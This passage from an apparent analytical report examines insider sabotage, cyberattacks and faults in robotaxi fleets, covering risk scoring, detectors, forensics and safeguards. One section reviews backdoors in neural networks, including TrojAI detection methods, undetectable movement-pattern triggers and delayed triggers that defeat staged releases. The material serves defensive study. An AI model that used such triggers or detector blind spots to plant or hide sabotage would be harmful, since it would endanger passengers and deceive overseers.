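The analysts wait until then to look for causes, such as a tired operator, a stolen login or an employee with a grudge. This order makes insiders harder to overlook, because a legitimate command can do harm even if nobody has broken in. However, STPA-Sec doesn't rank the dangers it finds, and a large system has many commands. A company could use it to list the dangers and then use TARA to decide which to treat first.

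### One tree for sabotage and mistakes

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Safety engineers developed it for breakdowns and errors, but nothing prevents them from adding deliberate acts. A simple tree for the harmful braking update could look like this:

- A harmful update reaches the whole fleet. This requires both of the following:
  - The company signs a harmful file, for any one of these reasons:
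    - A release manager picks the wrong file.
    - A developer hides harmful code in the right file.
    - An outsider steals the signing keys.
  - The checks before full release don't stop it, for any one of these reasons:
    - The tests don't cover this kind of fault.
    - Someone has removed the test that would reveal it.
    - Staff skip the trial on a few cars because they are late.

Putting sabotage and mistakes in one tree shows which safeguards work against both. For example, a compulsory trial on a few cars could stop the wrong file, and it could also stop the hidden code unless that code stays inactive during the trial.

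The probabilities of the tree's two branches can't simply be multiplied when one person can defeat both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistake leads the company to sign a harmful file in one release out of 1,000, and that the checks miss one such file in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful file signed by mistake reaches the fleet in one release out of 100,000. Now suppose that one developer can both hide the code and remove the test, attempts this in one release out of 50,000, and always succeeds. Sabotage is then attempted 50 times less often than mistakes occur, but it reaches the fleet twice as often.

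Nobody knows how often people attempt sabotage, so engineers should probably not assign a number to deliberate causes. They can still mark every place where the same person appears in both branches.

*Risk Assessment Graphs* proposes a similar diagram that uses feasibility points instead of probabilities. The analyst uses the points for the easiest action if an attacker needs only one of several, and adds up the points if the attacker needs all of them. Adding points can make insiders look less dangerous than they are. For example, two easy actions with 7 points each come to 14, which lowers the feasibility rating from high to medium, even though an engineer who can do the first may already have the skill and access for the second.

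### A thousand cars and one server

Average figures can also hide a common-cause failure. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 taxis independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any hour, one car stops every 10 hours on average, and the operator sends someone to fetch it.

Now suppose the cars never stop by themselves but all depend on one server, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. When it fails, all 1,000 cars stop. The average is again 0.1 stops an hour, because 1,000 stops every 10,000 hours is one every 10 hours.

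On paper, the two fleets are equally reliable. In the first, five cars would stop within the same hour only about once in 1,500 years. In the second, no car stops for about 14 months on average, and then they all stop at once. If 70 remote assistance agents each need 10 minutes per car, the last passengers wait more than two hours before an agent attends to them.

These figures are based on the assumption that the server fails by chance. A saboteur who can switch it off chooses when it fails, so the average can't be used to predict when the stoppage will come. The server is also a single target that can stop the whole fleet, which an attack on one car's electronics can't do.

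TARA captures this difference poorly. One likely death is enough for the highest impact rating, "severe", so a brake attack on a single taxi and the same attack on 1,000 can have the same risk value. Breier and Hou's proposal partly corrects this for hardware. They ask whether an attack on one unit helps the attacker reach others, for instance because every car contains the same secret key, and they require stronger evidence of protection if it does. Assessors could usefully ask the same question about servers, staff accounts and depots.

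Those parts of the service are also harder to fit into a TARA. The standard covers the electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). Analysts can include the back end as the start of an attack path, but if they follow a procedure designed around the vehicle, they may not think to ask who can edit the ride forecast or what happens if the assistance centre closes.

### Three assessments with different totals

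The NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks for the EU and selected 14 as top risks. It asked national experts from various sectors to name the most relevant risks, had the same experts rate their impact and likelihood, and then discussed the results in a workshop. The document defining the method is internal, so outsiders can't check how experts were supposed to decide between "medium" and "high" likelihood.

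The group's report concentrates on malicious acts because the experts mostly named these, although its legal basis allowed it to consider a wider range of threats. The list therefore has no obvious place for a faulty update like Jeep's or an unexplained outage like the one in Wuhan. Recorded incidents of that kind have stopped more cars than any known attack on an automated driving system.

Of the 14 top risks, 11 involve "an attacker" and three involve a hostile foreign state, but none is specifically about an employee acting alone. An "attacker" who manipulates an update could well be a release engineer, but a reader who pictures a foreign hacker will think of different defences.

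*Cybersecurity risk analysis of an automated driving system* (2023) examines one Level 4 system supervised by a control centre. The researchers modelled the system from interviews with a global truck manufacturer and found over 200 threat scenarios. Each scenario combines an attack on a particular part with the preparation needed to reach it and the type of attacker, so the analyst must at least consider who the attacker is.

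The scenarios led to 65 significant risks before the researchers took any security controls into account. The figure helps people choose those controls, but it doesn't show how many serious weaknesses the finished system would have. It also can't be compared with the EU's 14, because one team analysed a single design and the other asked experts about all connected and automated vehicles.

Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, scored 42 threats with DREAD, a scheme that averages scores for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works again), exploitability (how easy the attack is), affected users and discoverability (how easy the weakness is to find). They scored the threat from an insider in manufacturing at 3.6 and the threat from someone who fakes a sensor's identity at 3.0.

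The manufacturing insider scores higher than the fake sensor only because the insider is assumed to affect more users (4 against 1). Their other scores are identical, so the gap is weak evidence that insiders are more dangerous. The assumption is reasonable for someone who tampers with parts on a production line, but it would be wrong for someone who damages a single car. Because the scores are averaged, moving from the lowest to the highest score for affected users changes the overall score by only 0.6 points, and the manufacturing insider gets the same overall score as a breach of privacy through vehicle data.

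The table also has arithmetic errors. For three threats, the printed score is not the average of the five numbers beside it. The largest error is in the score for an attack on the car's modem, which is printed as 2.6 but should be 3.2.

Wong Paz and colleagues also assumed that people would rarely destroy sensors in the real world, because such attacks are loud and obvious. But the people who have smashed, painted and burned Waymo's taxis apparently didn't mind being noticed. Their attacks show how a risk table can go wrong when it is based on the assumption that attackers are cautious.

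These three assessments provide no basis for comparing the size of the risks from insiders and outsiders. They are more useful as checklists.

### Does AI make attacks easier?

AI tools that write code and search for weaknesses could reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. How much this changes the scores depends on what other obstacles the attacker faces.

Suppose AI cuts the outsider's work in the worked example from six months to one and lets a proficient person do what previously took several experts. The total drops from 50 to 32, which is still very low feasibility. Even if the attack took no time or skill, the outsider would score 25 for the secret information, the difficult access and the equipment, just enough to stay in the lowest band. The rating would change only if AI also helped the attacker get the information or the access, for example by deceiving an employee.

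The release engineer's feasibility rating is already high without AI, so AI can't raise it. AI might matter more for insiders with access but little skill, such as a depot technician who can connect a laptop to a car but couldn't write a program to run on it without help. The former ByteDance intern says he used GPT to help write his program, but he worked on AI models, so he might have managed without it.

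Scores change most in the middle of the scale. The electromagnetic attack described by Breier and Hou scores 27 for the first person to attempt it. If AI shortened the work from several months to one, the score would fall to 14, or medium. If a proficient attacker could then replace an expert, it would fall to 11, or high. Breier and Hou don't discuss AI, but they show that publishing a method has much the same effect, because the next attacker can skip most of the research. The drop is so large partly because the standard gives 17 points for up to six months of work and only 4 for up to one.

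The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. These tests give limited evidence about whether AI tools can already attack vehicles. If a model could break into a simulated company network, that would be evidence about the risk to a taxi operator's back end, including the servers that store and send updates. Unless the range included vehicle hardware and software, it would be much weaker evidence about the risk to a brake controller, because the attacker might have to buy the part, open it and experiment on it.

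A company can allow for this uncertainty without predicting how fast AI will improve. For each attack path, analysts can recalculate the score with the points for time and expertise set to zero. If the rating hardly changes, the protection comes from secrecy, limited access or the need for hard-to-get equipment. If it jumps from very low to high, the company has been relying on the attack being slow and difficult. It should then look for another safeguard before the car goes on sale, because the car may still be on the road ten years later.

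## How can sabotage be detected and told apart from a fault?

A detector compares what is happening with what normally happens or should happen, so it misses any sabotage that doesn't affect that comparison. An alarm also doesn't show whether anyone meant harm. Investigators have to work that out afterwards, which is usually harder than detecting the problem.

| Detector | What it compares | What it can miss |
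|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion detection on the internal network** | Messages between control units with those of normal driving | A false message with the usual timing and believable content |
| **Consistency checks between sensors** | Camera, lidar, radar and position data with one another | An attack that gives several sensors the same false object |
| **Plausibility checks on outside messages** | Another car's claims with physics, the receiver's own sensors and other cars' messages | A consistent lie about a place that nobody nearby can see |
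| **Fleet monitoring** | Each car with the other cars and with its own past | A small change that affects every car alike |
| **Backdoor tests** | A neural network's weights or responses with those of clean networks | A kind of trigger that the testers did not expect |
| **Staff monitoring** | A person's activity with their own past and their colleagues' | A harmful act that is part of the job |

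### False messages inside the car

In most cars, the control units exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), which has no built-in security. Some intrusion detectors check only the timing and order of messages, which is quick and works well against a flood of false messages. Others check the content and can detect, for example, a speed that does not match the engine's revolutions. Attacks are hardest to detect when they silence a genuine control unit and then send messages in its name at its usual rate.

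*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) tested five detection methods on seven public datasets. The table shows the balanced accuracy of three of these methods on traffic from five real cars. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of attacks caught and the percentage of normal traffic not flagged, so a detector that guesses at random scores about 50%.

| Car | Relationships between messages | Order of messages | Message statistics |
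|---|---|---|---|
| **Kia Soul** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
| **Opel Astra** | 50.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| **Renault Clio** | 90.0 | 71.0 | 87.2 |
| **Hyundai Sonata** | 98.8 | 82.8 | 98.3 |
| **Volvo V40** | 67.6 | 99.8 | 56.6 |

Each method did well on the data its inventors had used, but two did no better than guessing on another car. The Opel and the Renault are the fairest to compare because their recordings contain the same attacks, most of which the dataset's creators added after recording. An operator that runs two models of taxi would therefore have to test its detector on both.

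The other two methods read the content of messages. After some tuning, one of them caught 47.8 per cent of the attack traffic from a real car on a dynamometer (rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place) and wrongly flagged 25.9 per cent of the normal traffic. On recordings from a car on ordinary roads, it caught 16.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent. The other method's alarms were almost always right on the dynamometer data, but fewer than one in five were right on the road recordings.

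Published figures are often much better than these. *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports 99.9 per cent detection with 0.1 per cent false alarms on the Car-Hacking dataset, which comes from the Hyundai, and then assumes the same rates in a simulation of traffic messages. But Koltai and colleagues point out that the attacks in this dataset took place while the car was stationary, and the normal data came from driving. A detector could score well partly by learning to tell a parked car from a moving one.

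Some sabotage also looks just like a breakdown. The best of the three methods in the table had an F1 score of only about 0.14 at detecting a silent control unit, compared with 0.94 for a flood of messages. A technician could silence a unit by loosening its plug, but a few years of vibration could also loosen it.

### 720 false alarms an hour

Suppose that a single car's internal network carries 2,000 messages a second and a detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them. The detector would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average, or 720 an hour. At the 0.1 per cent rate measured on the Hyundai data, it would raise 7,200 an hour.

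Nobody could investigate that many false alarms, so the detector has to flag several messages before it alerts anyone. If it required three flagged messages within the same second, only about four false alarms an hour would remain, provided that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because an emergency stop produces a burst of unusual messages. And an attacker who needs only one or two false messages would stay below the threshold.

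### Asking another sensor, or another car

Checks between sensors are most useful when an attack corrupts only one of them. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) altered camera and lidar data so that both showed the same nonexistent object. The attack deceived a perception model with a success rate of 85.5 per cent on 400 recorded scenes. The test did not use a real car or laser.

In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose detecting spoofing by comparing a car's lidar scan with those of nearby cars, since a spoofer can typically attack only one vehicle at a time. If a nearby car with a clear view detects empty road where the victim's lidar shows a wall, the wall is probably false. The comparison can also reveal a real object that is missing from one scan. The method only works if another car is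 nearby and sends its true scan.

Cars can check each other's messages in a similar way. The receiver may test whether the sender could have reached its stated position since its last message, or whether the receiver's own cameras show a car there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on several kinds of misleading message, including random positions, random speeds, a fixed shift in position and true messages sent late. Random positions should be easy to catch because the car seems to jump about. A fixed shift of a few metres is harder to catch because the false track has the same shape as a real one.

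Those tests use VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated messages. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a newer version with 15 attacks, several driver profiles, and both city and motorway traffic, all of it also simulated. A good score on either version is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the detector would raise on real streets, where tall buildings disturb the satellite positions of honest cars.

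A car that suspects a sender can report it to a misbehaviour authority, which may revoke the sender's certificates, as Cassou-Mounat and colleagues explain. This should eventually stop someone who keeps reporting imaginary breakdowns. But the authority needs several independent witnesses, or a saboteur could use false reports to shut out an honest car. Because one car holds several certificates, it could send several reports that seem to come from different witnesses.

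### Comparing the cars in a fleet

If one taxi brakes hard three times as often as others on the same streets, it probably has a fault. An operator can find subtler problems by comparing groups of cars that share a software version, depot, technician or batch of parts. For example, if a technician sets lidars one degree off, each car might look normal on its own, but as a group they might brake late more often than the cars his colleagues calibrated.

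Comparing cars with one another fails if every car changes at once, because none of them stands out. The operator has to compare this week with last week instead, and rain or a football match may explain any difference. If an update goes to a few cars first, the operator can compare them with the rest of the fleet.

Operators publish very little about how well their monitoring works, but the recalls give a rough idea of how much response times can vary. Rivian noticed its faulty update within two hours, whereas Stellantis took four days to open an investigation into the Jeep update. Fleet monitoring depends on the back end, so an administrator who sabotages the fleet from there may be able to switch the monitoring off first.

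### Testing a network for backdoors

A developer may want to check a trained network it has bought, or one of its own that it suspects, for a backdoor. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, tested ways to do this. Its early rounds used networks trained to classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes, according to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020). This is closer to driving than most research on backdoor detection, but still far from testing a self-driving taxi's complete perception system.

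*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans in neural networks. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the network's weights without running it. It is fast but works poorly on large networks. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a wrong answer, such as a patch that makes the network read any sign as a speed limit. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme, but it takes a lot of computing power, and the number of possible triggers grows with the complexity of the input.

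The detectors also tended to adapt too closely to the examples they were developed on. In one round with language models, four detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. When they were tested on 12 models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, their performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. A weak backdoor might be enough for a saboteur targeting a large fleet, because a trigger that works one time in three will still work on many cars.

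Clean networks can also have triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. A developer who discovers that a certain advertisement makes the driving software miss pedestrians has found a serious danger but doesn't know whether anyone planted it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) states that an alert alone does not prove a backdoor. The paper's detector caught 92.4 per cent of the manipulated inputs to an image-retrieval model, with false alarms on 9.93 per cent of clean ones.

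Another option is to monitor the network while it works. *TMT* (2026) does this for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, by comparing their internal activity with that of normal runs. In simulations of a robot arm, it detected three kinds of backdoor in 100, 83.43 and 73.6 per cent of runs, with false alarms in 0.57, 8.57 and 0 per cent of normal runs. On a real arm with four tasks, it detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. If a driving version raised false alarms on 0.57 per cent of rides, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would produce about 2,300 false alarms.

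Published results for driving itself are less encouraging. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by nearby vehicles, so there is no visible object, such as a sticker or balloon, to look for. Smoothing the recorded movements before training helped somewhat, mainly against sudden braking. A second defence, which limits how much the network can learn from any one example, did not meaningfully prevent crashes.

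### A hundred innocent people

Staff monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, such as logging in at 3 a.m. or copying files from another team. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In a company of 10,000 people with one saboteur, it would probably flag the saboteur, but also about 100 innocent people, so less than 1 per cent of those flagged would be guilty.

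A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If the company examined the flagged people's recent code changes with equal accuracy, about one innocent person would remain, and a remaining suspect would have a nearly 50% chance of being guilty. Running another program on the same login records would add much less, because both programs would flag someone who works odd hours.

Research results can hide this problem because the test data contain far too many saboteurs. The most widely used dataset, from CERT, consists of invented logs for 1,000 staff over 17 months. One popular version has 70 malicious users, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). The monitor in the example would flag about 67 of them and only nine innocent people, so nearly nine in ten of those flagged would be guilty, even though the monitor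 is no better than before.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that, in a test on this version, one method cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6.32, few enough for a small team to check. Another method raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. The paper describes the test data as real, although they are synthetic.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models, both since superseded, on 381 normal logs and four from insiders. Both models found all four insider logs, but one had a false alarm rate of slightly more than 10 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labelled every log normal would have been right 99 per cent of the time without finding any insiders.

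CERT's data also leave out much of what a software company produces, including chat threads, work tickets and descriptions of code changes (*OrgForge-IT*, 2026). At a company developing automated driving systems, sabotage may well show up in these records, for example as a change to the braking code with no matching ticket.

### Why insiders are harder to catch

A release engineer who sends out a harmful file may do it from her own desk, at the usual time and with the usual commands. The company then has to examine the file to find anything unusual. If an outsider used her account, the login might come from an unusual place.

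An insider may also have influenced what a monitor treats as normal, because many monitors learn this from past records that their developers assume to be innocent. If she has exported test results every Friday for a year to prepare for sabotage, those exports are part of the normal pattern, and the monitor might raise an alarm only if they stopped.

Some insiders can also alter the evidence. In the system that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues describe, the manufacturer's remote administrator can update and configure the vehicle's software and "configure, read, modify" its audit logs. The same person could therefore tamper with a car's software and then edit the log that recorded it. If a supplier is hostile, the carmaker may have no record at all. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that a supplier can reach vehicles through hidden access routes that bypass many of the controls required for vehicle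 approval.

### Error or sabotage?

Suppose 40 taxis brake late one evening, a week after an update. Investigators would want several kinds of evidence, because any one kind alone can mislead them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Synchronised vehicle records** | Whether a command or update reached the cars before the trouble began | A clock that is 40 seconds wrong can make the effect appear to come before the cause |
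| **Signed logs held by another party** | That nobody changed the entries afterwards | Someone may have signed a false entry |
| **Version history** | Which change introduced the fault, and under whose name | The fault may have entered later, on the build server |
| **Access records** | Which accounts and badges were in use | Someone else may have used the account |
| **Reproduction of the failure** | Whether the suspected change really causes it | The trigger may be missing from the test |

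To protect a log from its own administrator, a company can include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who deletes or edits an entry then has to recalculate every later hash. If the company also sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an insurer, every minute, the recalculated hashes won't match the ones the outside party holds. The administrator could still stop the logging, but that would leave a gap with a known start time.

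Investigators can run old and new versions of the software on the same recorded scenes to find the first one that brakes late. *LAST-V2X* (2026) applies a similar idea to messages between cars. It reproduces traffic situations in a simulator to separate failures caused by degraded messages from those caused by the traffic itself. It also includes 100 scenes of normal traffic to check that the method doesn't report a message problem when nothing went wrong.

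Reproducing a fault can show that a line of code makes the taxis brake late, but not whether its author intended that, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Davis Lu's program checked whether his own name was still in the company directory, which is hard to explain as a mistake. It would also be suspicious if a developer removed the one test that would have caught the fault, or put the fault back after a colleague had fixed it.

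Concealment alone doesn't prove sabotage. A technician who accidentally miscalibrated six cars may delete the log for fear of losing his job, so investigators still have to find out what he was hiding. An employer's accusation isn't proof either, as the dispute between Tesla and Martin Tripp showed.

### What the black box leaves out

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The NIS Cooperation Group describes these storage systems as "black boxes that collect system and driver monitoring data". Their main purpose is to show whether the human or the automated system was driving.

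The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. It also logs when the driver overrides the system, when the car detects a collision, and when the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Entries include the date, the time to the second and, where relevant, the reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

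The regulation does not require the recorder to keep camera images, lidar data, the objects the software recognised or the messages on the internal network. It also does not require a record of remote commands and who sent them. If a malicious update made a car brake half a second late, the recorder might show that the system was on, that an emergency manoeuvre began at 18:42:07 and that a collision followed at 18:42:08. An accidental bug would leave the same entries, and times to the nearest second are too coarse to reveal the delay. The software version would probably be the most useful clue, because investigators can use it to identify which update to examine.

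A separate event data recorder keeps a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash. It can show when the brakes came on, but not when the software should have applied them.

Regulation No. 157 does not cover driverless taxis, though their operators record far more data for their own use than it requires. Those records may show whether an incident was sabotage or a fault, but the operator holds them, and it may have employed the saboteur or made the mistake itself.

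### When nobody publishes the cause

The official silence after the robotaxi outage in Wuhan is not good evidence of a cover-up or of the absence of an attack, because a company has reasons to keep quiet about both sabotage and mistakes. It may want to protect a police investigation into sabotage or hide a weakness that others could use, and it may fear lawsuits and regulators after a mistake.

A company's silence about an outage is evidence of sabotage only if silence is more likely after sabotage than after an accident. Suppose that 2 per cent of large outages are sabotage, and that companies keep quiet about 80 per cent of outages of either kind. If a company keeps quiet, the chance of sabotage is still 2 per cent. If companies instead keep quiet about 90 per cent of sabotage but only 60 per cent of accidents, silence raises the chance to about 3 per cent. That is far too low to accuse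 anybody, but it doesn't rule sabotage out.

Brief official statements also do little to distinguish sabotage from a fault. The "system failure" that the Wuhan police reported could have been an accident or an attack. "No evidence of an attack" may mean that investigators checked complete logs and found nothing, or that the logs were missing. A useful finding would include which part failed first, who could have changed it, and whether the records of those changes were complete.

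## What limits the damage, and what do the rules require?

Investigators may need months to decide whether a fault was sabotage, but most measures that limit the damage don't depend on knowing. If a bad update can reach only 100 cars, the rest of the fleet is safe from it whether the fault was deliberate or accidental.

The table lists the main safeguards for people, software and vehicles. Its entries are judgements about how each measure works, because there seem to be no published figures on how often any of these measures stops sabotage of a fleet.

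| Safeguard | How it works | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege** | Each account can do only what the job requires | Insiders, outsiders and errors | Delays when someone needs unusual access |
| **Two-person approval** | A second person must agree to a risky step | Insiders, errors, and outsiders with one stolen login | Staff time and slower repairs |
| **Separated duties** | Different people write, test, sign and release software | Mainly insiders, and some errors | More staff |
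| **Prompt removal of access** | The company closes accounts when people leave or change jobs | Former insiders, and outsiders who find old logins | Accurate records of who has access |
| **Reproducible builds** | Two teams build the same code separately and compare the files | Anyone who tampers with a build server, and build errors | A lot of engineering work |
| **Independent review** | Someone outside the project examines or tests the change | Insiders and errors, and outsiders who alter the code | Time of skilled people |
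| **Staged release** | A few cars get the update first | All three, unless the fault appears late | Slower repairs |
| **Rollback** | The car returns to an earlier version | All three, if the earlier version is sound | Storage, and the return of old defects |
| **Isolated control networks** | A gateway blocks most messages from connected parts of the car | Mainly outsiders | Hardware, and less convenient diagnosis |
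| **Independent braking** | A separate computer can apply the brakes | All three | Extra parts on every car, and some needless braking |
| **Fallback without the back end** | The car finds a safe place to stop by itself | All three, if the driving software still works | More computing and testing |

### Limiting what one person can do

Under least privilege, a depot technician's account might let him calibrate the sensors of a car that is in his depot during his shift, and nothing else. If he turns hostile or a stranger steals his password, the account can't be used to attack cars elsewhere. But people tend to accumulate permissions. An engineer who has moved from testing to signing to release management may still have the rights of all three jobs, and people rarely complain that they have too much access. Very tight limits can also cause problems. Someone who can't get permission at 3 a.m.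 to rescue a stranded fleet may borrow a colleague's login, and the access records will then name the wrong person.

Two-person approval requires two people for a single step, while separation of duties gives each step to a different person. A company can have the first without the second if, for example, two engineers can both write, sign and release code and approve each other's work. Separating their duties protects better against a hostile engineer, but a start-up with six software staff may not have enough people to do it.

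Approval also takes a lot of skilled work if people do it properly. If a company makes 50 changes a day and a careful check takes 20 minutes, the checks take almost 17 hours a day, or about two full-time engineers. A company might reasonably require a second approver only for changes to braking, steering, signing keys and fleet-wide commands, and let one person make minor changes, such as to the colour of a menu.

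Closing the accounts of people who leave takes little effort, and most of the saboteurs in CERT's study had already left their employer when they attacked. It works only if someone tells the people who manage the accounts about each departure. A robotaxi operator that uses a contractor's staff may not hear for weeks that the contractor has dismissed someone, so the contract should require notice before the dismissal. The operator must also change any password the person may have known, as the Texas Auto Center case showed.

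### Checking what goes into a release

In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Two teams can build a release on separate servers and compare the results. If the files differ, something went wrong on one of the servers or someone tampered with it. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stored in the file, and engineers have to remove all these differences before the comparison is useful.

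The comparison doesn't reveal malicious source code, because both teams would build the same malicious file. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and small random differences usually lead to slightly different weights. A developer can instead record a hash of the finished weights and check that the released weights match it. This reveals whether the weights were swapped after training, but not whether the training data was poisoned.

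Independent review of a neural network has to consist mostly of independent testing. A separate team could keep a set of driving scenes that the developers can neither see nor delete. An engineer who trained a network to ignore a certain kind of pedestrian then couldn't remove the test that would expose the sabotage, and an honest team would learn about gaps in its data. The secrecy would also make failures harder to fix, because developers couldn't see the scenes that caused them.

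### One per cent of 10,000 cars

Suppose an operator has 10,000 vehicles and sends a new version to 1 per cent of them. If a fault appears and the operator stops the release, only 100 vehicles are exposed to it. If no fault appears, the operator might continue with 10 per cent after three days and the rest after a week.

The first stage is more likely to reveal a fault that appears often. Suppose a fault makes a car brake late about once in every 1,000 days of driving. If 100 cars run the update for a week, they complete 700 days of driving, and the chance that the fault appears at all is roughly 50 per cent. In the whole fleet it would appear about 10 times a day. A staged release therefore works very well against an update that disables the car at once, but much less well against a rare fault.

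A staged release, in which the operator updates a few cars and watches for problems before updating the rest, can fail completely against a delayed trigger. A saboteur who knows the release schedule, as a release engineer would, could write code that does nothing for 30 days. The first 100 cars would drive normally, so the operator would update the other 9,900, and a month later all 10,000 would fail on the same morning.

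Testers may catch hidden code that is triggered on a fixed date by running the software with the clock set forward, but this will not catch a trigger that depends on a place, a remote command or an object in the road. Rolling the car back to its stored previous version may not remove the hidden code either, because that version may also contain it if the company has released another update since the code was added.

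A more robust defence is to keep part of the fleet on an older version for longer. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cars were several releases behind, they would keep running when a trigger in the newer software stopped the rest. But the operator would have to maintain two versions, and the older one would lack recent fixes, so the operator would be giving up everyday safety to protect against a rare event.

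Urgent repairs raise a similar problem, because a cautious release of a brake fix leaves 9,900 cars with faulty brakes for longer. Operators therefore need a fast route for emergencies, but a saboteur may try to use it by claiming that a harmful update is urgent. Requiring a more senior second approver on the fast route would help, as long as one is available at any hour.

### Safeguards inside the car

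A gateway separates a car's connected parts, such as the entertainment system, from the network that controls the brakes and steering, and passes only messages on an approved list. Gateways became an obvious precaution after the attack on the Jeep in 2015, but a gateway is itself a computer with weaknesses. In 2023, researchers got from Bluetooth to a popular car's control networks through an entertainment app, the wireless chip and a security gateway, according to the NIS Cooperation Group.

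Isolation does little against an insider who sends a harmful update, because the gateway has to let genuine updates through. A manufacturer could require a cable connection for any change to the brake software, which would force a remote attacker to find another route. But the manufacturer could then no longer fix that software remotely in 10,000 cars overnight, and the main risk would shift to the technicians who make the changes.

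An independent braking safeguard is a small separate computer, perhaps with its own radar, that brakes if a collision is about to happen, even if the main driving software has commanded the car to accelerate. This helps whether the command came from a hacker, a hostile engineer or a bug. The safeguard has to be independent of the main software, because if the same team writes both programs and sends them in the same update, one person can disable both. A false radar reading could also make the safeguard brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

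The road in Wuhan might have been cleared if the cars had been able to pull over without the back end. This ability protects against a failed server, a jammed signal or a hostile administrator, but not against someone who has corrupted the software that drives the car to the hard shoulder.

### Who may stop the whole fleet?

An operator that discovers a malicious update wants to stop every affected car at once. An emergency stop can contain the attack, but anyone who controls it can also paralyse the fleet, so the safeguard is an attractive target itself. The UN's new regulation on automated driving permits remote termination of an ADS, according to a UK presentation summarised in UNECE's *UN R155* (2026). (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum where governments write international vehicle rules.)

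Ordering automated cars to stop in traffic can hurt people even when the order is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has 400 cars on the road and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that last night's update is malicious. A malicious update would cause 20 serious crashes over the next hour, so doing nothing means two expected crashes. An immediate stop leaves 400 cars standing in traffic, and if other vehicles hit one in 200 of them, that also means two crashes. If the operator instead orders the cars to pull over, which takes five minutes, and other vehicles hit only one in 4,000, the expected number of crashes is about 0.3, including those the update may cause during the five minutes.

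Ordering the car to pull over is the best choice in this example, but it relies on the software that the operator suspects. If that software no longer responds to commands, the only fallback may be a separate computer that can brake the car but can't steer it out of its lane.

Several kinds of stop order seem more sensible than a single emergency stop. One employee could be allowed to tell cars to finish their trips and accept no more passengers, because a false order of that kind costs money but hurts nobody. An immediate stop could require two people, and each order could cover only one city, so that a stolen login can't stop the whole fleet. The stop system should also be separate from the server that sends updates, so that an attacker who takes over that server doesn't also gain control of stops.

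Requiring two people to approve a stop delays it. If the second person takes four minutes to answer the phone, the cars run malicious software for four more minutes. The operator also has to decide who can cancel a stop. An attacker can cancel a genuine stop if cancelling is easy, but making it hard may leave thousands of passengers waiting on the roadside because of a false alarm.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

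In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 155, an approval authority must approve the cybersecurity of a new vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities it uses to deal with cyber risks from development until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The manufacturer must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment of the vehicle type, including supplier-related risks, and protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies.

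The authority checks documents and tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. If the manufacturer underrates the danger from its own staff, the tests may focus on other risks. The certificate for the management system lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with a mitigation for each. Several of these threats concern insiders or people an attacker has used.

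| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| **1.1 and 3.1** | Staff abuse their privileges on back-end servers, to attack vehicles or extract data | Security controls that minimise the risk of insider attack |
| **12.3** | Someone manipulates the software before an update process that is itself intact | Secure update procedures |
| **15.1** | Someone tricks an owner, operator or maintenance engineer into loading malware or enabling an attack | Defined roles and least privilege |
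| **15.2** | People don't follow security procedures | Defined procedures, and logs of actions and access |
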